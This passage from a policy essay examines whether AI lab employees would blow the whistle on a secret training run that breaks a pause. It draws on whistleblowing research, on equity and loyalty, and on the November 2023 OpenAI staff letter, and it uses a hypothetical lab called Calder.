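In studies of real whistleblowers, money seems almost secondary. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and spanning 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, press reports and academic work to record dozens of facts about each case, including why the person came forward.

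At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) had a moral motive. At least ten bore a grudge, and eight (27%) had a financial motive. The financial figure is low partly because only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, is the only one who may have acted for money alone. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly.

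The dataset is even less informative about equity. Beri and Baker recorded whether retaliation, legal trouble, social pressure, harm to the organisation or doubt that anyone would act had discouraged each person, but they had no category for a fall in the value of the person's own shares. Also, 43% of the cases concerned government bodies, whose staff don't own shares in their employer. A much larger study by Waytz, Dungan and Young, described in ProMarket, has the same limit because it used a survey of about 42,000 federal employees. It found that moral concerns mattered more than practical ones such as personal benefit.

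Everyone in Beri and Baker's sample spoke up, so it is easy to underestimate whatever keeps people silent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who know about a fraud, 800 think it is wrong. Half of those 800 hold a lot of stock and half hold none. If 10% of the troubled people without stock report the fraud, but only 1% of those with stock do, there are 44 reports. If another six people report because of a grudge or a reward, 44 of the 50 whistleblowers, or 88%, have moral motives, almost exactly the proportion that Beri and Baker found. But stock has kept nine in ten of the stockholders who would otherwise have spoken from reporting the fraud. A researcher would have to talk to some of the 950 people who said nothing to discover that.

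Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and gathered what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but the information was too sparse to publish. It would be useful because silent colleagues may have reasons unrelated to pay. In *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, Ercole (2026) mathematically models one such reason in Britain's health service. Colleagues who privately believe a report may still refuse to support it because giving evidence would expose their own conduct. Everyone on the project at Calder has helped with the run, so all fifty might have that worry whether or not they own shares.

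The same caution applies to loyalty. Beri and Baker found only two whistleblowers who had been discouraged by the likely effect on their organisation, but the most loyal witnesses may be missing from the sample.

### From false accounts to a covert run

Staff at AI labs hold far more equity. The estimated median holding at Anthropic is around $10 million, several thousand times the $1,600 in the invented example. This makes it easier to believe that equity could silence someone, and it removes one of the puzzles about the fraud study. Because staff already hold so much, a lab also doesn't need to grant extra options when it starts a covert run, so an outsider watching for a suspicious rise in grants would probably not see one.

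However, past exposures have cost shareholders less than Joan's example assumes. A 2010 study of public whistleblowing allegations by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over five days, and by 7.3% when the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. If Calder's shares fell by 7.3% instead of 30%, Joan's expected loss would drop to about $2.4 million, and protecting her job would remove most of it. Proof that a lab had faked its pause might lower its share price more than an allegation that investors could doubt.

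Options at a lab can also be much less sensitive to the share price than those at an ordinary listed company, which usually sets the exercise price at the market price on the day of the grant. If that company's shares then rise from $25 to $30, its staff would gain $5 a share by exercising, and a 7.3% fall in the price would wipe out 44% of that gain. Anthropic's average exercise price is so far below its listing price that the same fall would cost its option holders less than 8% of their gain. Lab staff have more money at risk in total, but a week's fall in the share price is less likely to wipe out their entire gain.

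Silence might be worth less to Calder's shareholders than it is in an accounting fraud. When a company falsifies its accounts, exposure reveals that some of its value never existed. Calder's successor model would be real, and investors might keep paying for it after the scandal unless a regulator or a court kept it off the market.

Equity seems likely to reduce reporting at AI labs, mainly because the sums are so large and much of the stock can't yet be sold. Beri and Baker also expect AI whistleblowers to have unusually much to lose, since they may be giving up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry. But the research doesn't support any particular estimate of how many people would stay silent, and the best-documented experiment found no significant difference between option holders and other employees.

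These studies are least helpful about staff who think the secret is justified. Falsifying accounts is plainly wrong, and few people would tell themselves that it protects the public. A covert run might break no law if the pause was voluntary, and Calder's leaders can say that it keeps a dangerous technology out of worse hands. Owning stock could make that argument easier to accept. Scheetz and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bocian and Wojciszke, who found that people who benefit from an immoral act are much more tolerant of it. If Joan's shares have that effect on her, she may never weigh what she would lose by reporting, and she could honestly deny that money was keeping her quiet.

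## Loyalty to colleagues, to the company and to its mission

Joan might keep quiet about the covert run even if she owned no Calder shares, because reporting it would feel like a betrayal. Psychologists who study whistleblowing often define loyalty as concern for the well-being of one's group. At an AI lab, that group could be as small as the eight people who sit nearby or as large as the whole company. Some staff feel loyal to a person or an idea instead.

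### Four objects of loyalty

Some staff are loyal to a leader, often one who hired them or backed their work. Suppose Calder's chief executive gave Joan her first research job when nobody else would. If he ordered the run, reporting it would probably end his career, so her loyalty would be a reason to stay silent. If his deputies started it without his knowledge, the same loyalty would be a reason to tell him immediately. Staff may be more willing to cover for a good boss than a bad one. Bryant and Merritt (2019), in *Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior and Positive Leader–Employee Relationships*, hypothesised that when a leader treats employees fairly, the relationship this builds makes them more willing to act unethically for the leader's benefit.

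Joan also has friends at Calder. One of them set up the cluster and wrote the false description of what it does, so a report could cost him his job. Another works on the policy team and keeps assuring regulators, in good faith, that the pause is in effect. Joan can protect the first friend by saying nothing, but then the second may repeat the false claim under oath.

Attachment to the company itself is close to what researchers call organisational identification, which is how far people treat membership of an organisation as part of who they are. If Joan thinks of herself as a Calder person, she will want to spare Calder a scandal. But if she believes that a few executives are putting Calder at risk without telling the board, she may report the run to protect the company.

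Mission identification is attachment to the goal an organisation says it serves. Calder tells its staff that it exists to make advanced AI safe for everyone. Joan could decide that the run betrays that goal and that Calder's leaders no longer deserve her help. She could also decide that Calder has to stay ahead to achieve the goal, and that breaking one promise matters little by comparison.

Real whistleblowers describe conflicts like these. *Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) recounts the case of Sophie Zhang, who in 2020, shortly after Facebook fired her, leaked a memo alleging that the company had knowingly let prominent politicians misuse its platform. Zhang said she had been caught between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world as a whole. Outsiders rarely get such a clear statement. When staff rally round a lab, as most of OpenAI's did in their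 letter of November 2023, it is hard to tell which of the four loyalties motivated them.

### Loyalty against fairness

The best-known experiments on whistleblowing treat it as a choice between loyalty and fairness. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, recruited people online and asked them to write short essays in favour of one value or the other. In two of the experiments, participants then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. In a third, they saw a fellow worker's careless typing and could recommend barring that person from future jobs. The table gives the average answers on a seven-point scale, where higher means more willing to report.

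| Experiment | Participants | Wrote in favour of fairness | Wrote in favour of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined offences | 142 | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| Imagined offences, repeated | 151 | 4.67 | 4.30 |
| Another worker's poor typing | 157 | 4.36 | 3.72 |

A few minutes of writing changed the answers by about half a point. The effect was largest when the offender was someone close. In the first experiment, average willingness to report a family member was 4.44 after the fairness essay and 3.56 after the loyalty essay. For a stranger, the averages were 5.48 and 5.37, a gap that could easily be chance. This suggests that loyalty would weigh more on Joan if she had to name a friend than if she could report "the company".

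Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a time when they knew about someone's wrongdoing and either reported it or stayed silent. Those who had reported it rated fairness as a stronger motive than loyalty, at 7.98 out of 10 against 4.72. Those who had stayed silent rated loyalty at 7.55 and fairness at 4.51. People may revise their motives in hindsight, however, and loyalty is a more flattering reason for silence than fear.

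It is also hard to tell how much of the effect is due to loyalty. In the study of imagined offences, people wrote essays arguing that either fairness or loyalty mattered more, so the gap could come from fairness encouraging reports, loyalty discouraging them, or both. In a separate survey of 83 people, those who ranked fairness above loyalty were more willing to report, with a modest correlation of 0.28. Neither value predicted willingness on its own.

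The same team tested loyalty in real workplaces in the study of US federal employees that ProMarket described, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019). About 3,770 of the employees surveyed in 2010 had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Of these, 1,764 told somebody with the authority to act and 1,312 told nobody. Most of the rest told only friends, family, co-workers or someone the survey didn't identify.

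In this survey too, more loyal employees were less likely to report wrongdoing, but only slightly. Each extra point on a four-point loyalty scale lowered the odds of reporting by about 12%, while each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for others raised them by 32%. When Dungan and colleagues controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, the loyalty effect became marginal. The loyalty scale also combines worries about harming the agency's reputation, getting someone into trouble and souring relations with co-workers, and the last is partly worry about oneself.

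In a smaller follow-up with 150 American workers, loyalty was the strongest of 14 predictors of whether people said they would report. Loyalty therefore seems to predict answers to a hypothetical question much better than it predicts accounts of what people did. Dungan and colleagues point out that what predicts intentions doesn't always predict behaviour, and that earlier meta-analyses and reviews found inconsistent links between moral values and whistleblowing.

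The survey provides little evidence about external reports, because only 359 employees used a channel that the researchers counted as external, and 272 of those had also reported internally. Loyalty didn't predict which channel people chose, but employees who thought their agency treated people fairly were more likely to keep the matter inside the agency. So if Calder is a fair employer, it could hear about Joan's worries before anyone else does.

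Other experiments found that loyalty can encourage reporting. Dungan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman in which reminding people of loyalty to their group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour. Van Houwelingen and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on which group people have in mind. Across three studies with 929 participants, people focused on loyalty were more likely to report when they thought about the situation in broad, abstract terms. The third study linked this to a stronger sense of belonging to humanity as a whole, although the link was only correlational. An engineer rushing to fix a training run probably isn't thinking in such broad terms, so loyalty may be less likely to lead them to report.

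### Reporting one's own team

Anvari, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *The social psychology of whistleblowing*, explain these mixed results with a theory of when members of a group will report its wrongdoing to outsiders. They based the theory on a review of earlier research, not on a new experiment. A potential whistleblower belongs to the group that has done wrong and also to a larger one that contains it, such as a profession or a society. The more she identifies with the larger group, the more reason she has to report. Identifying with the smaller group can also give her reason to report if its members disapprove of what was done. On this theory, Calder's staff would be more likely to report a broken pause if they thought of themselves as AI researchers first, and if AI researchers generally condemned breaking pauses.

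Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, used the same federal survey and a separate experiment with invented scenarios to compare close-knit workgroups, where people said that a spirit of teamwork existed, with less friendly ones. Members of close-knit groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by one of their own but more likely to report wrongdoing by outsiders. Bergemann and Aven suggest that friends protect each other when one of them does wrong, and support each other against retaliation when one of them reports an outsider. They also cite a study of US Naval Academy cadets, in which 30% had seen breaches of the honour code and kept quiet out of loyalty to their peers.

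If a lab confines a covert run to a close team, the people who know most about it will have friendships that favour silence. Better witnesses may come from a close team elsewhere in the company, such as the security staff or data centre operators. They are more likely to back each other up, and they have no friends on the project to protect. But they know less, so they would have to recognise the run from its power use or odd paperwork.

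Having taken part in wrongdoing may do more than friendship to keep people silent about it. In *Omertà in intragroup cheating* (Rullo, Presaghi and colleagues, 2023), British participants played an online investment game with two fictitious partners, presented as either fellow Britons or foreigners. After a staged computer error, participants had to type in their own winnings, which gave them a chance to cheat. One partner then boasted in a chat window about having cheated.

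In the first experiment, with 103 people, 74% of those playing with compatriots cheated, compared with 2% of those playing with foreigners. Then 8% reported the boastful partner if he was a compatriot, compared with 28% if he was a foreigner. A second experiment, with 212 people, removed the chance to cheat for about half of them. Among those who could cheat, 5% reported a compatriot and 21% a foreigner. Among those who couldn't, 25% reported a compatriot and 19% a foreigner, a difference that was not statistically significant. So shared nationality seems to have kept people silent mainly by tempting them to cheat too.

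Nationality is a weak bond compared with four years of working together, and the percentages are rough because only three of the 59 people in one condition reported anyone. But the result fits Ercole's model, in which witnesses stay silent to protect themselves. Joan may call her reluctance loyalty when much of it comes from not wanting to explain what she was doing in April. If so, she is most likely to report in the first few days, before she has done much of the work.

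Closeness doesn't always protect a wrongdoer. Psychologists describe a "black sheep effect", in which people judge members of their own group more harshly than outsiders for the same offence. SF Magazine's *Strong team identity and internal whistleblowing* describes a 2021 study in which accounting students were more likely to report someone who changed accounting estimates for no legitimate reason if they shared a social identity with that person. The seriousness of the offence may also matter. Misch, Over and Carpenter (2018), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, showed 96 five-year-olds puppets that misbehaved. By Rullo and colleagues' account, the children were less likely to tell on puppets from their own group, at least for minor offences. If adults are similar, it matters a good deal whether Calder's staff see the run as a fraud on the public or as a technicality.

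### Doing wrong for the company's sake

Staff would have to actively hide the run, not just fail to report it. Someone would have to write the false description of the cluster and answer the evaluators' emails. Researchers call such acts unethical pro-organisational behaviour, meaning unethical acts intended to benefit one's employer.

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) surveyed employees in two field studies for *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. They found that identifying strongly with an employer predicted unethical behaviour on its behalf only among people who also believed strongly in reciprocity, the principle that if a company treats you well, you should do something for it in return. They had expected identification to predict such behaviour on its own. BYU's account of the research, *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, gives lying to placate customers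 and shredding documents as examples. Because these were surveys, they can't show that identification caused the behaviour, and people may not admit to such acts even anonymously.

AI labs are good at making staff feel indebted to them, because they offer interesting work, clever colleagues and very large grants of stock. Research on equity usually treats a grant as a stake that the employee might lose, but it can also feel like a gift. An engineer who has sold all her shares might therefore have no financial reason to stay silent, but still feel that reporting a broken pause would betray a company that had been generous to her. No study seems to have tested this at an AI lab.

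Umphress and Bingham (2011) also proposed that decent people can end up doing such things through neutralisation, in which they stop noticing that the act has a moral side. At Calder, staff would call the false description of the cluster "the external wording", and somebody would have the job of keeping it consistent.

### Whether believing in the mission produces silence

One view is that staff at mission-driven companies are more likely to stay silent than staff at ordinary ones, because they will forgive almost anything done for the cause. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of strong organisational identification, describes how people whose needs come to depend almost entirely on belonging may suppress their own doubts and support unethical behaviour.

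The opposing view is that committed employees report wrongdoing because they care about the organisation, while indifferent ones stay silent. Bergemann and Aven note that most research treats whistleblowing as an attempt to help the organisation, and some writers call it an act of loyalty to the employer. A dissertation, *Understanding the cognitive and affective underpinnings of whistleblowing*, likewise treats it as an extreme act that members perform on their group's behalf, at great personal sacrifice.

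Both views are about people who identify strongly with their organization, so the strength of that feeling can't settle which view is right, but the content of the mission might. Suppose two hypothetical labs, Frontrunner and Bulwark, have each promised to pause but are secretly training. Frontrunner tells recruits that it exists to build advanced AI before anyone else, while Bulwark tells them that it exists to make advanced AI safe.

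At Frontrunner, loyalty to the mission gives nobody a reason to report, because the pause was a concession to outsiders and the covert run continues the work everyone joined to do. An engineer might still report it because she hates lying, but her attachment to the mission would make that harder.

At Bulwark the covert run looks like a betrayal, and the lab should expect more objections because it has spent years hiring people who would mind. But its leaders also have a better excuse. Any safety lab that trains frontier models has to explain to recruits why it builds something it considers dangerous, and a common answer is that careful people need to be at the frontier. Staff who accepted this argument when they joined are already used to it, and would have to take it one step further to accept the covert run.

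Bulwark's staff are therefore likely to split, and the wording of the mission could determine how many take each side. "Make AI safe" can justify either pausing or racing. A promise never to train past a stated point without outside approval is much harder to reinterpret, and if a lab repeats that promise to every recruit and then breaks it, its staff have a specific reason to feel betrayed.

Real labs send recruits mixed signals. OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people do, which sounds like Frontrunner. Yet in its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic presents itself as closer to Bulwark. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly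 tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Hiring such people probably weakens the financial motive for silence, but it could strengthen either of the two responses to a betrayed mission.

OpenAI has already given some staff reason to feel betrayed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, says the company broke a public promise of a fifth of its computing power, which had helped to recruit many of the people on his safety team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms, said he had joined hoping it would invest much more in safety as its models improved, and resigned after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. This supports the idea that committed people object when a mission slips. But Kokotajlo left and criticised the company in public, which is different from staying long enough to document a secret and then disclosing it.

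### Whether anyone owes a company loyalty

Joan could also ask whether she owes Calder any loyalty. The philosopher Ronald Duska argued in the 1980s that employees don't owe their companies loyalty, because loyalty belongs to relationships such as families and friendships, where people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward. A company exists to make money and keeps its employees for as long as they are useful. On this view, an employee who exposes the company's wrongdoing isn't being disloyal.

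Robert Larmer replied in 1992 that people can be loyal to those who give them nothing back, as a parent can be to an ungrateful child. But he thought whistleblowing was "entirely compatible with employee loyalty", a phrase Waytz and colleagues quote. Being loyal to someone means caring about their real interests, and helping them do wrong may not serve those interests.

Duska and Larmer would probably both allow Joan to report the run, but they would advise her differently on how to go about it. If Duska is right, she can ignore her feeling of disloyalty and weigh the harms and her other obligations. If Larmer is right, she owes Calder something, perhaps a serious attempt to stop the run from inside before she goes to anyone else. His argument becomes strained if her report would destroy the company, because it is hard to see how bankruptcy could be in Calder's real interests, even if honesty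 is.

Duska's argument seems stronger on what Joan owes the company, but it leaves much of her reluctance unaddressed. Her friends at work are real friends, and his argument doesn't make it easier to get them sacked. AI labs also tell their staff that they exist for something other than profit. But if that purpose is what makes Calder worth being loyal to, the loyalty depends on Calder pursuing it. Waytz and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's phrase "larger loyalty", which suggests that Joan could see a report as loyalty to everyone the pause was supposed to protect.

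### Free to warn, but not to disclose

Even if Joan owes Calder no loyalty, she has promised to keep its secrets, and many people in AI take such promises seriously for reasons that have little to do with affection for their employer. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, defended keeping them in June 2024, in reply to the open letter that demanded a "right to warn". He said that lab staff who worried about AGI had always been free to say so in public, that lab leaders had supported them, and that the only rule was "don't break trust! Don't share confidential info."

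Achiam thought the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous even if they meant well. He also thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to sink a launch or criticise it afterwards. He agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection, but said it would have been enough to protect discussions of risk that left out confidential material.

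That would have been enough for most of the warnings lab staff have wanted to give. An engineer can say that AI could kill everyone, that the labs are moving too fast, or that a voluntary pause would be easy to fake, all without revealing anything confidential. But to report a covert run, she has to say which cluster it is on, when it started and what it is training, and Calder has made all of that confidential. Achiam's rule lets her tell a conference that labs might cheat, but doesn't let her tell anyone outside the company that hers is cheating. A company could use the rule to stop staff from reporting almost any broken promise by making the evidence confidential.

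Freedom to criticise a lab may even make staff more willing to keep its secrets. A lab that lets its staff talk openly about catastrophe has treated them better than most employers would, and secrecy can seem a fair return. Outsiders might also take this openness as a sign that staff would tell them about a broken pause, even though revealing one would have very different consequences for the speaker.

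Reputation gives people another reason to follow the rule. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now runs the evaluation group METR, had signed one of its restrictive exit agreements. She said money had never influenced her decisions about speaking, but wanting to be known as someone who honoured agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information, probably had some effect. She thought confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power, including the power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, did more to restrain criticism. Evaluators need labs' trust to get access, so the people best able to understand a violation may also be among the most careful about disclosing one.

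Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with Achiam about the effect on meetings. She said colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a product, because they trusted her to be reasonable. She also mentioned an anonymous hotline for staff who suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety policy. But both examples concern objections raised inside a company, and neither would help Joan if Calder's leaders had approved the run themselves.

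Achiam's concern about individual judgement is serious. Joan could be wrong about what the April run is, and a rule that lets anyone publish secrets when they feel morally obliged to will sometimes protect people who have misunderstood what they saw. But there are many possible rules between that one and Achiam's. Joan could tell a regulator or an evaluator, in confidence, that Calder has been training a successor since April, and say where the cluster is. She wouldn't have to hand over the model, the code or anything about how the training works.

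## What the November 2023 OpenAI staff letter shows

In November 2023, about 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. Staff had several reasons to sign, and only some of them would also keep a person quiet about a covert training run. The letter is the best-known case of an AI lab's staff uniting behind their chief executive, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that such staff would not expose their employer.

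### Five days in November

OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board whose job was to put the company's public mission ahead of profit. On 16 November, four directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They announced the decision the next day, a Friday, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he quit the company.

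Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive but soon sided with Altman. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, she told a director on Sunday night that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman for a new AI unit led by Altman.

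Staff had a letter to the board ready by that night. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages between Altman and Murati that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the letter. Murati replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

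The letter became public on Monday 20 November with 505 signatures, about 66% of the staff, by OODA Loop's count. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, which adds that the directors were prepared to find out whether people would leave. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, so they never found out. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

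### What the staff demanded and threatened

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the end of the letter. The signers wanted the board to appoint two new "lead independent directors" (they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd), reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they would "imminently" take the step of leaving to join Altman at Microsoft, though they said only that they "may choose to resign", which left each signer free to stay.

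Leaving would also have been unusually easy. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured staff that it had jobs for all of them. The head of the software company Salesforce also publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

Most of the signers' complaints were about the board's behaviour. They accused it of jeopardising their work, negotiating in bad faith and replacing Murati against the company's interests. They also objected that it had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

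Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, calling for his own resignation three days after the board announced the dismissal he had voted for.

Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, writes that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped staff draft the letter. Altman, who stood to gain most from it, was discussing when to send it. The letter was therefore partly an organised campaign, though staff could still have signed it sincerely.

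### Trust in Altman and anger at the board

Many staff seem to have liked and trusted Altman. He had said in an interview that he personally approved every hire at OpenAI, so many may have felt they owed him their jobs. Over the weekend, many posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered several with hearts. But the sentence praises the staff, and the letter has far more about the board's failings than about Altman's merits. It is hard to tell from either how many signers wanted Altman in particular and how many just wanted the crisis to end.

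The evidence of anger is clearer, because the signers explained it themselves. Fung, reporting for CNN, writes that they complained the board hadn't backed up its claim that Altman lacked candour. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors they would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Even Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had never got a clear explanation for the dismissal.

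The board did have reasons. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to the other three directors by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. In a May 2024 interview for The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly misinformed them about the company's safety processes.

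Ordinary staff knew little or none of this when they signed. An engineer can reasonably side with a boss who has just been fired for unspecified dishonesty if the engineer has seen no example of it.

But ignorance can't explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return, because they knew the case against him better than almost anyone. Sutskever wrote the memo, and he has said under oath that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati.

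### A share sale at $86 billion

When the board dismissed Altman, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were planning to buy shares from OpenAI's staff in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. Shontell reports that the offer was due to close in early December and that no money had changed hands. She judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The South China Morning Post's sources said that Thrive was still pressing ahead, assuming it could get him back.

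Some investors were also considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. A week earlier, sellers had been offering blocks of shares at prices that implied the company was worth more than $100 billion.

The letter raised the financial stakes further. Once 505 people had threatened to leave, anyone who stayed risked owning shares in a company with only a third of its staff left. Each new signature therefore gave employees who agreed with the board a stronger financial reason to want Altman back.

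Toner believes that the coming sale influenced some signers, and it very likely did. But money can't easily explain why 97% of staff signed. Suppose 100 of the 770 staff had joined too recently to have anything to sell. Only 23 people didn't sign, so at least 77 of those 100 must have signed with no December payout to protect, though they might still have cared about what their shares would be worth later. Sutskever said under oath that he hadn't worried about losing his equity.

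### Keeping the company alive

Three signers testified under oath that they signed because they wanted to stop OpenAI from falling apart. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever told the court he signed to try to save the company from destruction. Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had created chaos and had at times been deceptive. She backed his return anyway because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

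Rosie Campbell, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial. She signed the letter, which threatened a move to Microsoft, hoping to prevent that move.

These are three of the 747 signers, two of them were senior executives, and they testified more than two years later. Saving the company is also a more respectable motive to give than money or fear. Still, their explanation fits Toner's. She said staff heard early on that either Altman would return at once, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company would be destroyed. In her view there were other options, and the eventual outcome was neither of those two. But staff who believed these were the only options could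 have signed without admiring Altman.

The dispute over the mission is particularly relevant to a covert run. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her position has some support in OpenAI's charter, which promises to help a careful rival. The letter's signers quoted her remark as evidence that the directors were unfit to serve. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that she definitely wasn't in November 2023.

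Many signers seem to have believed that serving the mission required keeping the company alive. Someone who thinks this way, or who fears, as Campbell did, that a less careful company would take over, could also stay silent about a covert run.

### The cost of a missing name

Some people may have signed without wanting what the letter asked for. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when social or career pressure leads people to publicly state a view they do not hold. In communist Czechoslovakia, for example, people signed the Anticharter, a denunciation of the dissidents' Charter 77, partly because they feared losing their jobs.

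Toner thinks fear played a large and under-reported part in the OpenAI letter. She says staff had seen Altman retaliate against critics, and those who'd had bad experiences with him were afraid to oppose his return in case he won. Piedmont Exedra reports that her fellow director McCauley testified that, after the dismissal, the board received reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Toner and McCauley both lost their board seats in the dispute, so they have an interest in believing that the staff didn't mean what they signed.

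Microsoft's offer may have made it harder to refuse to sign the letter. Altman would be the boss whether he returned to OpenAI or staff joined him at Microsoft. An employee who wanted to avoid working for him would have had to stay at what was left of OpenAI or find a job elsewhere.

The safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few who didn't sign, has said there was pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should go, but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board to replace it, although it did ask for two independent directors. So staff who didn't sign didn't necessarily support the board.

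OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner a few months later and accused him of leaking information, which he disputes. He says that before he was fired, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis (Transformer, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed its exit agreement, and that he refused.

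By his own account, he was dismissed rather than only warned because of a memo about weak security that he had shared with the board, so it would be a stretch to say that he lost his job for not signing. A lawyer's questions came months later, and nobody deciding whether to sign in November could have known about them. But if his account is accurate, the company did take an interest in what people had done that weekend, and any colleagues who had expected this were right.

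An example with invented numbers shows how fear could inflate the total. Suppose 400 of the 770 staff want Altman back and sign immediately. Another 200 have no strong view and sign once more than half their colleagues have. A further 147 privately agree with the board but sign once three quarters of the staff have, because a missing name would now stand out. The last 23 never sign. The count rises from 400 to 600 to 747, the same as the real total, even though only 52% of the staff wanted Altman back.

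Suppose 20 of the original 400 supporters had opposed Altman's return and refused to sign. The count would have stopped at 380, just short of half. A small difference in private opinion can therefore produce a large difference in signatures. Late signatures are also weaker evidence of opinion than early ones, and at OpenAI, 242 people signed after the letter was public with 505 names.

Nobody knows how many of the real signatures were like this. An anonymous ballot that weekend would have helped, but there doesn't seem to have been one. Anyone who signed out of fear had a good reason not to admit it while Altman was still in charge.

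### From signing a letter to hiding a run

Signing the letter was lawful, and executives signed it too. Joan would be reporting against her managers' wishes, while bound by a confidentiality agreement and with several million dollars at stake. Signing was much easier than that, so it is weak evidence of how much a person would sacrifice for her employer.

Joan has also seen Calder break its promise, whereas the signers were judging an accusation that came with almost no evidence. Nobody asked OpenAI's staff to conceal a violation that weekend. They showed that they would back a leader against a vague charge, but some of them might have reacted very differently to proof.

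Someone who signed a petition because she was afraid to leave her name off is unlikely to give evidence in public. But she was afraid of being seen to dissent, so some of the most reluctant signers could turn out to be good sources if they had a trustworthy anonymous channel.

Exposing a covert training run would also take fewer people than the letter did. The letter worked because hundreds of people signed it, and it didn't depend on any one of them. The 23 people who didn't sign made no difference to its success, but any one of them could expose a covert run if they knew about it.

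Unfortunately, a letter like this could help management keep such people away from a secret project. If Calder chose 50 people at random from a staff of 770 that included 23 non-signers, it would have about a 79% chance of picking at least one of them. If it could see who had signed, it could exclude them all. Some of the 23 may only have been on holiday, but a cautious manager could exclude them anyway.

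Some signers also revealed damaging information. Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 and later testified that the company was abandoning its commitment to safety. Murati and Sutskever had confidentially given the directors evidence against the chief executive weeks before they signed. That was an internal complaint rather than an external report, but it took some courage. An outsider who saw only their signatures would have taken them for loyalists.

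Their reversal is less encouraging. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to Altman's dismissal. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The executives who had complained about Altman later tried to play down what they had said, according to Toner, but the board still had their screenshots. A regulator who hears about a covert training run from a nervous insider should ask for documents early, because the insider may not repeat the story once the company is in danger.

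### How much the letter should change an estimate

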